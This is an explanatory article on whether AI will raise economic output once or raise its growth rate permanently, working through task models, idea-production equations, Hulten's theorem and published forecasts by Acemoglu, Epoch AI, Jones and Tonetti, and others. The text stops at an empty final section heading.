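# Will AI raise output once or make it grow faster for good?

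## The difference between a higher level and a faster growth rate

Artificial intelligence (AI) can increase an economy's output in two ways. It can lift output to a higher path, along which it then grows at the old rate, or it can raise the growth rate itself. Economists disagree about which to expect. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares forecasts ranging from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, to about 30 points, from a model by the research organisation Epoch AI. Measuring forecasts by extra growth a year hides the difference between the two effects, because one extra point looks the same whether it lasts ten years or for ever.

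### The terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year, and GDP per person is that value divided by the population. US GDP per person has grown by around 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). At that rate, income doubles about every 35 years.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a factory gets 5 percent more from the same workers and machines, its TFP has risen by 5 percent. The Cato Institute's *Understanding the Growth Slowdown* explains that economists use TFP growth as their best measure of how fast innovation raises output. GDP per person usually grows somewhat faster than TFP, because better technology also makes more machines worth buying.

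A level effect moves output to a higher path, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect raises the growth rate permanently, so the gap from the old path keeps widening. The standard example of a level effect is an increase in saving. *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (Lucas, 1988) analyzes it in a model where people invest part of their income in machines and technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. People who save more end up with more machines each and a higher income. But each additional machine adds less output than the one before, so the extra saving eventually only maintains the larger stock. Income then stays higher than in a society that saves less, but grows no faster.

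Explosive growth, in the strict sense, is growth whose rate itself keeps rising. Suppose growth starts at 2 percent a year and rises in proportion to output. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that about 6, and in the model output becomes infinite after 50 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the term for models with this property. No real economy could grow this way indefinitely, so the models can only describe growth before some limit binds. Other authors call any growth above 30 percent a year explosive, even at a steady rate. At 30 percent, output doubles about every two years and eight months.

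### Two paths that look alike for ten years

Take an economy of size 100 that grows 2 percent a year. On path A, AI adds 10 percent to output, spread over ten years, and growth then goes back to 2 percent. On path B, growth is 3 percent for good.

| Year | No AI | Path A (level effect) | Path B (growth effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 20 | 149 | 163 | 181 |
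| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 |
| 100 | 724 | 797 | 1,922 |

In year ten, output is 100 × 1.02^10 × 1.10, or 134.1, on path A and 100 × 1.03^10, or 134.4, on path B. Growth over the decade averages 2.98 percent a year on A and 3 percent on B, a difference too small for any statistical office to measure. After that, A stays 10 percent above the economy without AI, while B's lead over that economy grows to 63 percent by year fifty and 165 percent by year one hundred.

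A decade of faster growth does not show whether an economy is moving to a higher level of output or will keep growing faster for good. In American business, TFP grew 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 but only 0.6 percent a year from then until 2022, according to figures from Jones. In manufacturing, the rate fell from 1.6 percent to 0.4 percent. Someone looking only at the growth rate in 2003 could not have known that it would fall.

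A level effect can still be large. Suppose AI doubled output over ten years, on top of the usual 2 percent growth, and then added nothing more. Growth would run at 9.3 percent a year for that decade, faster than in almost any boom on record, and then drop back to 2 percent. This pure level effect would keep the economy ahead of path B until year 71, so most people alive at the start would be better off with it than with path B.

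Some forecasts include both effects. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work accounts for about 60 percent of the economy's value, which gives a one-time gain of 18 percent. In their most optimistic projection, this gain arrives over ten years, faster innovation permanently adds another percentage point to annual growth, and output nearly doubles in twenty years. Cunningham lists this projection as 2.8 points of extra growth a year, apparently 1.8 points for the one-time gain, which would end after the first decade, and 1 point for the lasting increase.

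### Tasks that cannot replace each other

The work AI leaves to people partly determines whether an economy moves onto something like path A or path B. Economists study this with task models, in which output needs many tasks and either people or machines can do each one.

A café has one cook, who can make 20 meals an hour, and one waiter, who can serve 20, so it sells 20 meals an hour. The owner buys a machine that cooks 200. The café still sells 20 until the cook starts waiting on tables too, which raises sales to 40. A second machine, ten times faster than the first, doesn't raise sales any further because serving has become the bottleneck. A bottleneck is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output.

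The café is an extreme case, because no amount of cooking makes up for a meal that nobody serves. Most work is less rigid. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. For two equally important tasks, done in amounts x and z, the usual formula for output is

Y = (½x^ρ + ½z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

With one unit of each task, output is 1. Suppose a machine then raises x tenfold while z stays the same. Output rises to 4.3 if σ is 2, and to 3.2 if σ is 1 (where the formula becomes the square root of x times z). If σ is 0.5, output rises only to 1.8, and even an unlimited amount of x cannot push it past 2. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential, and progress in one task alone can raise output only up to a limit. There is no such limit when σ is 1 or higher.

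There is some evidence that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1 in the real economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, assume this in their model and call the essential tasks weak links. Trammell and Korinek (2023) make the same assumption in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, and report that the elasticity between labour and capital as a whole is today no greater than 1. Rougher evidence comes from computing. Desktop computers now hold 100 million times more transistors than people had at their disposal in the 1970s (Jones, *AI and Our Economic Future*), but productivity has not risen by anything like that much.

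A σ below 1 doesn't settle whether AI will raise output once or make it grow faster for good. The café's ceiling of 40 meals holds only while people do the serving, and a serving machine would lift it. If machines take over more of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling keeps rising, and the repeated level effects add up to sustained growth.

### Where lasting growth comes from

In most modern growth theory, invention keeps output per person rising in the long run because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A firm needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but, as Jones puts it, someone needs to write the code for a spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas and on the number of machines per person.

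Jones describes the production of ideas with one equation:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by TFP, and R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress; if it is ¾, they make about 1.7 times the progress. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research, or how fast new ideas become harder to find as the stock grows.

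If β is zero, the last term drops out and doubling research (with λ at 1) permanently doubles the growth rate, so hiring more scientists has a growth effect. If β is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder, and the same hiring has a level effect.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests whether β is zero, in which case research effort and productivity growth should rise together. American research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015, doubling about every sixteen years, while TFP growth stayed flat or fell. The paper estimates that β is about 3.1 for the whole economy if λ is 1. At that value, each time TFP doubles, the research effort needed to sustain the same growth rate rises by a factor of 2^3.1, or more than eight.

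The best-known case in the study is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Chip density grew by a steady 35 percent a year, but by the end of the period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even so, β for chips is only about 0.2, because density rose so much over the same period. This means each doubling made the next one about 15 percent harder, a much smaller increase than in the economy as a whole.

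The economy-wide figure is less certain than its precision suggests. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, accepts that the estimate follows if λ is well above zero, but finds no evidence for that assumption in the American data. In those data, research rises but growth does not. That pattern could come from ideas getting harder to find, or from extra researchers contributing very little, for instance because experiments have to run one after another. Trammell and Korinek similarly object that the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from the data, at about one third, but not whether both are high or both are very low. Fortunately, the effect of a bigger research effort on the eventual stock of ideas depends on the ratio rather than the separate values.

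To see why, start with steady growth. For the growth rate to hold still, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means that

long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R.

With research effort growing at 4.3 percent a year, λ at 1 and β at 3.1, ideas grow by about 1.4 percent a year. This formula includes the growth rate of the research effort but not its size.

Suppose the world doubles its research effort overnight and keeps it at twice what it would otherwise have been. At first, the growth rate of ideas doubles too. But as the stock of ideas, A, rises above its old path, new ideas become harder to find and growth falls back. The process ends when A^3.1 is twice as high as it would have been, which makes A higher by a factor of 2^(1/3.1), or about 1.25.

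| Years after the doubling | Growth of ideas per year | Lead over the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 10% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 18% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 23% |
| In the end | 1.4% | 25% |

Permanently doubling research eventually raises the stock of ideas by 25 percent but doesn't change long-run growth. The result barely depends on how one separates λ from β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of ¾ and a β of 2.4, which give an eventual gain of 24 percent. It also matters that the faster growth fades slowly. After ten years, the lead is 10 percent, the same as it was for paths A and B, and growth is still visibly above its old rate.

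Lasting faster growth requires research effort to keep growing at a higher rate. To permanently raise the growth rate of ideas by one percentage point, research effort would have to grow by 7.4 percent a year instead of 4.3, doubling about every ten years. For growth to be explosive, the growth rate of research effort would have to keep rising.

People alone are unlikely to supply the continued growth in research effort that lasting economic growth requires. In Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950. The rest came from longer schooling, a better match of people to jobs, and a rising share of the population in research, each of which has a limit. Much of the familiar 2 percent growth rate therefore came from a series of one-time increases in the level of output, and Jones expects that growth could slow markedly as these sources run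 out. This makes the old rate a poor baseline for judging AI's effect. AI could add a full percentage point to growth and the measured rate might barely change, because the gain would offset that slowdown. The limits on human research also explain the interest in AI that does research, since firms can add copies of a program as fast as they can add computers to run it.

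## Why cheaper tasks may give only a one-time gain

Suppose a bakery spends $5 of every $100 of its costs on bookkeeping, and new software makes bookkeeping a fifth cheaper. The bakery saves $1, so its total costs fall by 1 percent. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, extends this arithmetic to a whole economy:

rise in TFP ≈ the sum, over all tasks, of (share of total spending × fall in cost)

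The theorem holds for small savings in any economy with efficient markets, however easily firms can substitute one task for another. When a task gets slightly cheaper, firms rearrange their work, but this adds almost nothing to the direct saving because they were already dividing their spending efficiently among tasks.

This kind of saving is a level effect. The bakery keeps its extra dollar every year, but it gains a second dollar only if bookkeeping gets cheaper again.

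### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to ten years of AI. He estimated that tasks exposed to AI make up 20 percent of GDP and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of them, which leaves 4.6 percent of GDP. In those tasks AI cuts labour costs by 27 percent. Labour accounts for only 53.5 percent of the value of the exposed work, so the overall saving is smaller:

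0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP therefore ends the decade 0.66 percent higher, which is about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year.

The 27 percent is the average of two results from studies of workers. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals with access to ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40 percent less time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support agents resolved 14 percent more problems an hour with an AI assistant. Both studies date from 2023 and used much weaker models than today's.

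Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two calculations.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
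| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate differs from Acemoglu's mostly because they expect firms to hand over more work to AI, equal to 30 percent of GDP rather than 4.6 percent. They disagree much less about how well AI does the work. But both estimates are of a one-time rise in the level of output, and neither calculation includes a reason for growth to stay higher once firms have handed over the work.

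Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high. The early studies cover tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is no objective outcome for an AI system to learn from. Allowing for these tasks brings the estimate below 0.53 percent. His estimate had hardly changed by June 2026, when *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported it as about 0.55 percent over the next decade. He expected firms to profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks, and GDP to rise by 1 to 1.5 percent. He said larger gains would require AI that lets workers do things they could not do before.

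The formula covers only cheaper production, so it leaves out any effect of AI on science. This is a serious omission because new ideas are the main source of lasting growth. Acemoglu accepts that AI could transform research, but he excludes this effect because he thinks discoveries are unlikely to change the economy on a large scale within ten years.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that even very capable AI will spread slowly, because companies, professions and regulators take years to change how they work. Electricity is an often cited precedent. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

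### How large a level effect could be

If AI spreads quickly and cuts costs sharply, the same kind of arithmetic gives very large gains. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works through three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper.

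| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost where people or firms use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

GDP rises more than TFP because firms also invest in more machines, including computers, to do the automated work. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is growing 15 percent a year. By then, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60 to 45 percent.

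Most of the 15 percent annual growth comes from AI spreading to more work, and that spread has a limit, so the faster growth may be temporary. Cognitive occupations account for about 62 percent of work in the model, and the scenarios leave out advances in robotics. Once AI did all the cognitive work, output could keep growing faster only if the cost of that work kept falling or new ideas came more quickly.

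The paper's starting values also allow a rough check on Acemoglu's forecast. Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 AI affects 14 percent of tasks and that 10 percent of that work is done with AI. With their range of cost savings, Hulten's formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.38 percent, already about half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. But the inputs are shaky. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, the 10 percent comes from surveys of whether firms use AI at all, and the cost savings are assumptions informed by trials.

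Faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assume that research receives a set share of GDP, so when AI raises GDP by 32 percent, research effort also rises by 32 percent. The stock of ideas then grows by about 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.67. By 2030 the extra growth has had little time to accumulate, and the stock is only 0.6 percent above its old path. If research stayed at the higher level indefinitely, the stock would eventually settle about 10 percent above that path.

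This supports Acemoglu's decision to leave out science, at least over a few years. But Korinek and colleagues say their result is probably a lower bound, because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. In the model, a discovery makes people more productive but never helps to automate another task. The model therefore can't produce the runaway growth that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed is possible when machines take over research as well as production.

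### What unlimited progress in some tasks would do

Hulten's theorem is an approximation that can be badly wrong for large cost savings. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, so each further cut in its cost matters less. Computers fit this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously.

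Jones and Tonetti take the argument to its limit by asking what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive. Suppose those tasks account for a share s of all costs, and all other tasks for 1 − s. With these weights in place of the two halves, and both amounts, x and z, starting at 1, the earlier formula for output becomes

Y = (s·x^ρ + (1 − s)·z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ is again (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so x^ρ shrinks to zero as x grows without limit. Only the second term remains. With z still at 1, output has risen from 1 to

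(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table gives the result for three groups of tasks. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. Cognitive labour makes up about a third if it earns half of all wages, as Jones and Tonetti assume. The last row covers all tasks except those that account for 5 percent of costs.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
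| Software (s = 2%) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive labour (s = 1/3) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All but 5 percent (s = 95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, free and unlimited cognitive work would make the economy only 19 percent larger.

This figure is too low as a forecast, because the formula keeps the amount of every other task fixed. That leaves the displaced workers idle, like the café's cook before he started waiting on tables. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks, the labour in those tasks would double, and output would rise by about 48 percent at σ = 0.3, even with no new machines. If the stock of machines eventually doubled too, the gain would be 138 percent. The move could take a long time, since an unemployed accountant would have to retrain to become an electrician, but it would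 make the eventual gain considerably larger.

The results also depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured precisely. Jones and Tonetti use estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, and treat these as an upper limit on σ. One review of these studies argues for an average of 0.3, while more recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, but note that estimates of the elasticity between tasks fall both below and above 1, and that the ceiling disappears above 1.

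More recent work assumes tighter bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a calculation by Jones in which GDP rises by 19 percent when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which now counts as half of the economy's inputs. The formula would give 35 percent at σ = 0.3, but it gives 19 percent at σ = 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites in a discussion of Jones and Tonetti's paper.

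Suppose that 5 percent of tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. Output could still rise 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, but growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. In the paper's simulations, that rate is 0.5 percent a year, well below today's growth. Spending would shift until almost all of it went to the tasks that improve slowest, which would slow the whole economy. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease.

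### How quickly the bottlenecks might disappear

A ceiling is permanent only if some tasks are never automated. To estimate how fast machines might take over the rest, Jones and Tonetti started with how fast machines had taken over tasks in the past. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each task at different dates.

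According to these answers, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over roughly 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. Combining this with official productivity data, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, with machines still improving at the tasks they already did, later TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. Past growth therefore depended on a series of level effects, as machines kept taking over new tasks.

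Relying on ChatGPT's judgment is a weakness. If the true rate of automation were half the estimated rate, the estimated gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the weak link in their results.

One simulation of future growth uses a model in which new ideas improve machines, and better machines help produce new ideas. If automation follows its historical pattern, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. In this model, whether people keep 3 percent of tasks permanently or machines eventually do everything makes almost no difference for the next 75 years.

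The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry did. Growth then passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060 unless people still do some essential tasks, in which case growth eventually falls back.

These figures come from the March 2026 version, and later figures are higher. In slides from May, Jones shows growth reaching 13 percent in the fast simulation, and Bayesian Investor gives 2040 as the date. The historical simulation hardly changed.

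The blogger behind Bayesian Investor accepts the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He or she thinks robots will match a typical human at general physical work by about 2030, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation implies a much later date. Machines would then be doing the essential tasks too, so a low σ would no longer tie growth to the slow improvement of people. Energy and other physical limits could still become bottlenecks. The forecast also depends on robots improving as quickly as AI has at cognitive work, which is far from certain.

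## How automating labour and research could keep raising growth

If machines could do every essential task, the size of the workforce would no longer depend on the number of people. Firms could turn part of each year's output into more machine workers, which would produce more output the next year. They could also use output to fund research by machines, and the new ideas would raise output further. In growth theory, these two feedback loops have different effects on growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones analyse both with the same task model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

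### Building workers out of output

Saving more normally raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because each additional machine adds less when the number of people is fixed. If machines need no operators, the thousandth can add as much as the first. Suppose machines produce output worth 40 percent of their own value each year, firms reinvest half of it, and 5 percent of the machines wear out annually. The stock of machines, and output with it, then grows by 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15 percent a year, so saving more raises the growth rate itself, even without new ideas.

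New ideas speed up growth. If better technology raises the machines' yearly output from 40 to 44 percent of their value, growth rises from 15 to 17 percent. Steady technical progress therefore keeps raising the growth rate. This is explosive growth in the strict sense, although output stays finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production greatly raises growth under almost any standard assumptions, even if people still do all the research.

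*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a paper from Epoch AI, estimates how fast this loop could run without technical progress. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the computing hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if the economy saved at least a fifth of its income, as Western countries have in the past. But the price covers only computing, and AI workers would also need robot bodies for physical jobs such as plumbing.

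Land and other natural resources could slow the loop, since firms can't build more of them. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to these resources below 5 percent. If that share stayed at 5 percent, output growth would settle at 20 times the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP), compared with about 1.5 times today. TFP growth of 1 percent a year would then support output growth of 20 percent. If resources became a bottleneck, their share of income would rise, and growth would eventually fall to the rate at which technology made them more productive.

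The loop also changes if people keep some of the tasks. Aghion and colleagues assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. If automation then stops partway and there is no other technical progress, growth fades to zero, so automation has had only a level effect. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is steady:

growth rate = (fraction of remaining tasks automated each year) / (1 − σ)

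At σ = 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2 percent. People concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the labour on each one keeps rising. The formula holds only if there are plenty of machines for the automated tasks. In the long run machines do almost everything, yet in one of the paper's simulations they earn only about a third of income, because the tasks left to people are scarce and expensive. Growth can therefore stay steady if automation is always nearly complete, but would become explosive if automation were complete.

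### Epoch AI's simulation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation of the world economy built around this loop. Investment buys computer chips and research on better chips and software. The resulting computing power determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each. The default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.61, so the tasks AI can't yet do act as bottlenecks. TFP in the wider economy stays constant, so extra growth comes mainly from digital workers and other machines.

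*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in its default simulation can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions: AI developers invest too little in research because others get much of the benefit, investors are unsure whether AI will ever automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other work. With all three, when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, growth is still 12 percent a year, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak.

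Such rates don't by themselves imply a growth effect. At GATE's σ, if 30 percent of tasks became infinitely productive and the people who had done them moved to the other 70 percent, effective labour would rise about 2.5-fold. Output would rise by 80 percent even before firms bought more of their other machines. Spread over three years, that is growth of roughly 22 percent a year, but it would end if automation went no further. GATE's faster growth lasts because automation continues until machines can do everything. Models of this kind usually predict that growth then levels off at a high rate, since nothing in them keeps raising TFP. GATE also caps the efficiency of chips and software, and it caps total computing because computing gives off heat.

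Potlogea and Ho consider GATE's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They are also puzzled that the model puts the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, or about a quarter of world output, when its starting value for actual spending on AI computing is $200 billion a year. Adding underinvestment in research and investor uncertainty to the model lowers the ideal level only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main reason for the gap, and they accept that investors may see problems the model leaves out. For example, it has no delay while firms adopt new technology and doesn't treat robotics separately from other automation. Since growth in GATE depends on this investment, the dates it forecasts deserve much less trust than the mechanism it describes.

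### Paying for ideas with output

Now suppose that people still produce all the goods but machines do all the research. In the earlier equation for ideas, research effort R then grows with output, and output grows with the stock of ideas, A. Substituting A for R gives, for a constant population,

growth rate of A = a constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, every new idea speeds up the search for the next. Aghion and colleagues show that output then becomes infinite at a finite date. If λ equals β, growth is steady. If λ is less than β, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the amount of research that output can fund, and growth fades unless the population grows.

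Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ is only about a third of β for the economy as a whole. When TFP doubles, output doubles too and can pay for twice as many machine researchers, but keeping ideas growing at the same rate requires more than eight times as many. Trammell and Korinek therefore find that automating research alone might raise long-run TFP growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows 1 percent a year, that means from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

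Machines might get more out of research than people do. As research has employed a larger share of the population, the average ability of researchers has probably fallen, whereas a laboratory could run many copies of its best AI model. Correcting for the fall in ability raises the estimated ratio of λ to β to about three fifths, which is still below 1. In other theories, growth has a ceiling if experiments have to run one after another, however many machine researchers there are. Companies might also invest less in research if new inventions displaced theirs almost immediately.

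Even without explosive growth, automating research could have a large temporary effect. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, which is about the number of human researchers in the world. The combined computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling about every ten months. A burst of research would also mean that machines could do production work sooner. Automating research could therefore lead to lasting growth by starting the other loop, even if it gave only temporary growth on its own.

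### When people closed the loop

For most of history, people created the feedback loop that machines might create in future. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. World growth sped up considerably over the past 10,000 years. The loop broke around 1900 because of the demographic transition, in which richer societies began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people.

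Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applied this history to AI, arguing that if AI could replace workers, the workforce would once again grow with output and the old acceleration could resume. *Explosive growth from AI automation* reports that Davidson tentatively gave a 30 percent chance of growth above 30 percent a year this century, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI being developed. It puts the odds of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at "about even". It considers regulation one of the more serious obstacles, though regulation would probably require lasting cooperation between countries.

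The main doubt comes from the rough estimates of output and population in the distant past. Researchers disagree about how reliable these estimates are and how well a gradual acceleration fits them. Growth clearly rose with the Industrial Revolution, but something other than a feedback loop between output and ideas, such as better institutions, could have caused that one rise. The history makes such a loop plausible but doesn't establish how strong it was.

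### Adding the loops together

Partial automation of production can be enough for explosive growth if research is fully automated. Under the formula in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, with λ at 1 and β at 3.1, machines would need to account for more than about 68 percent of production. Machines' share today, measured by capital's share of income, is about a third.

That calculation treats all research alike, but ideas for chips and software seem to be much easier to find than ideas in general. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model these fields separately. Growth is explosive in the strict sense if

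fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has automated: fY in producing goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware (chip) research, and fA in all other research. Each β measures how fast ideas get harder to find in one field. Labour's share of income is 1 − α, here about 0.6.

The four terms measure how much an increase in AI labour leads to further increases. Suppose the supply of AI labour rises by 1 percent. The extra labour improves software, which lets the same chips run more AI workers, and improves chips, which provide more computing for the same money. It also raises output, which pays for more chips. Each term is the percentage by which AI labour eventually rises again through one of these routes.

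| What AI automates | Term | Value at full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Production | fY | 1 |
| Software research | fS/βS, with βS = 1 | 1 |
| Chip research | fH/βH, with βH = 0.2 | 5 |
| All other research | fA/((1 − α)βA), with βA = 3.1 | 0.54 |

If the terms add up to 0.5, an initial gain of 1 percent brings another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent and so on, for a total of 2 percent. The loop doubles the gain but does not permanently raise the growth rate. If the terms add up to exactly 1, each round is as large as the last, and growth can continue at a steady rate. If they add up to more than 1, each round is larger than the last, and growth keeps accelerating.

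Automating every task in all four areas would give a sum of 7.54, so automating a little over 13 percent of tasks in each area is enough to pass 1. Automating just over 20 percent of chip research alone would also be enough, since 0.20/0.2 is 1. Automating all software research brings the sum only to 1, but adding 5 percent automation in the other three areas raises it to 1.33. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation of this last case, with values based on recent AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years.

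The threshold is low mostly because of chips, which supply two thirds of the total. Trammell and Korinek caution that the estimate for chips assumes the industry's progress came from its own research rather than from advances elsewhere. If βH were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automation in all four areas would rise from 13 to 28 percent. The result for software is just as sensitive to βS. *GATE* uses estimates equivalent to a βS of 0.8, at which full automation of software research would give 1.25 and cause explosive growth on its own. At a βS of 1.25, it would give only 0.8. Nobody has measured βS precisely enough to choose between these cases.

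### How fast automation has to advance

The condition assumes that σ is 1, so no task is a strict bottleneck and the work AI does stays just as important however much AI labour there is. The threshold of only 13 percent is a reason to doubt that assumption, because, as Aghion and colleagues note, computers already analyze data, solve equations and help run experiments for researchers, and research has not exploded.

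Suppose AI does half the tasks in chip research, and these tasks initially account for half of the spending. The chip term is then 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, well above the threshold for an explosion. At GATE's σ of 0.61, a tenfold increase in AI labour makes these tasks so cheap that their share of spending falls to about 18 percent. The term falls to 0.18/0.2 = 0.9, and chip research can no longer sustain an explosion by itself.

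Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The task model of Aghion and colleagues indicates roughly how fast that is. The table shows the share of tasks AI must do to keep half of the spending as AI labour grows relative to human labour.

| AI labour, relative to the start | Tasks automated, σ = 0.61 | Tasks automated, σ = 0.3 |
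|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 71% | 83% |
| 100 times | 86% | 96% |
| 1,000 times | 94% | 99% |

In an explosion, each tenfold increase in AI labour takes less time than the last, so automation has to speed up too. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, machines would have to take over almost all research tasks by the time AI labour had grown a hundredfold. A few essential tasks that only people can do, such as approving a clinical trial or repairing a specialised instrument, would eventually end the acceleration. But even with σ below 1, growth could be very fast for a long time before then.

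Physical limits would remain even under full automation. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants improved only modestly and can't exceed the efficiency that thermodynamics allows. If energy is essential and improves slowly, it limits growth. Chips have a limit too, which GATE sets by default at 100,000 times the computing per dollar available at the start of 2025, leaving room for a great deal of growth before that limit binds. Research can also run out of good ideas. In the condition of Davidson and colleagues, each β would then rise and the three research terms would shrink towards zero. Fully automated production would still contribute 1, which is enough for steady growth but not for an explosion.

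## What productivity data, markets and forecasters show so far

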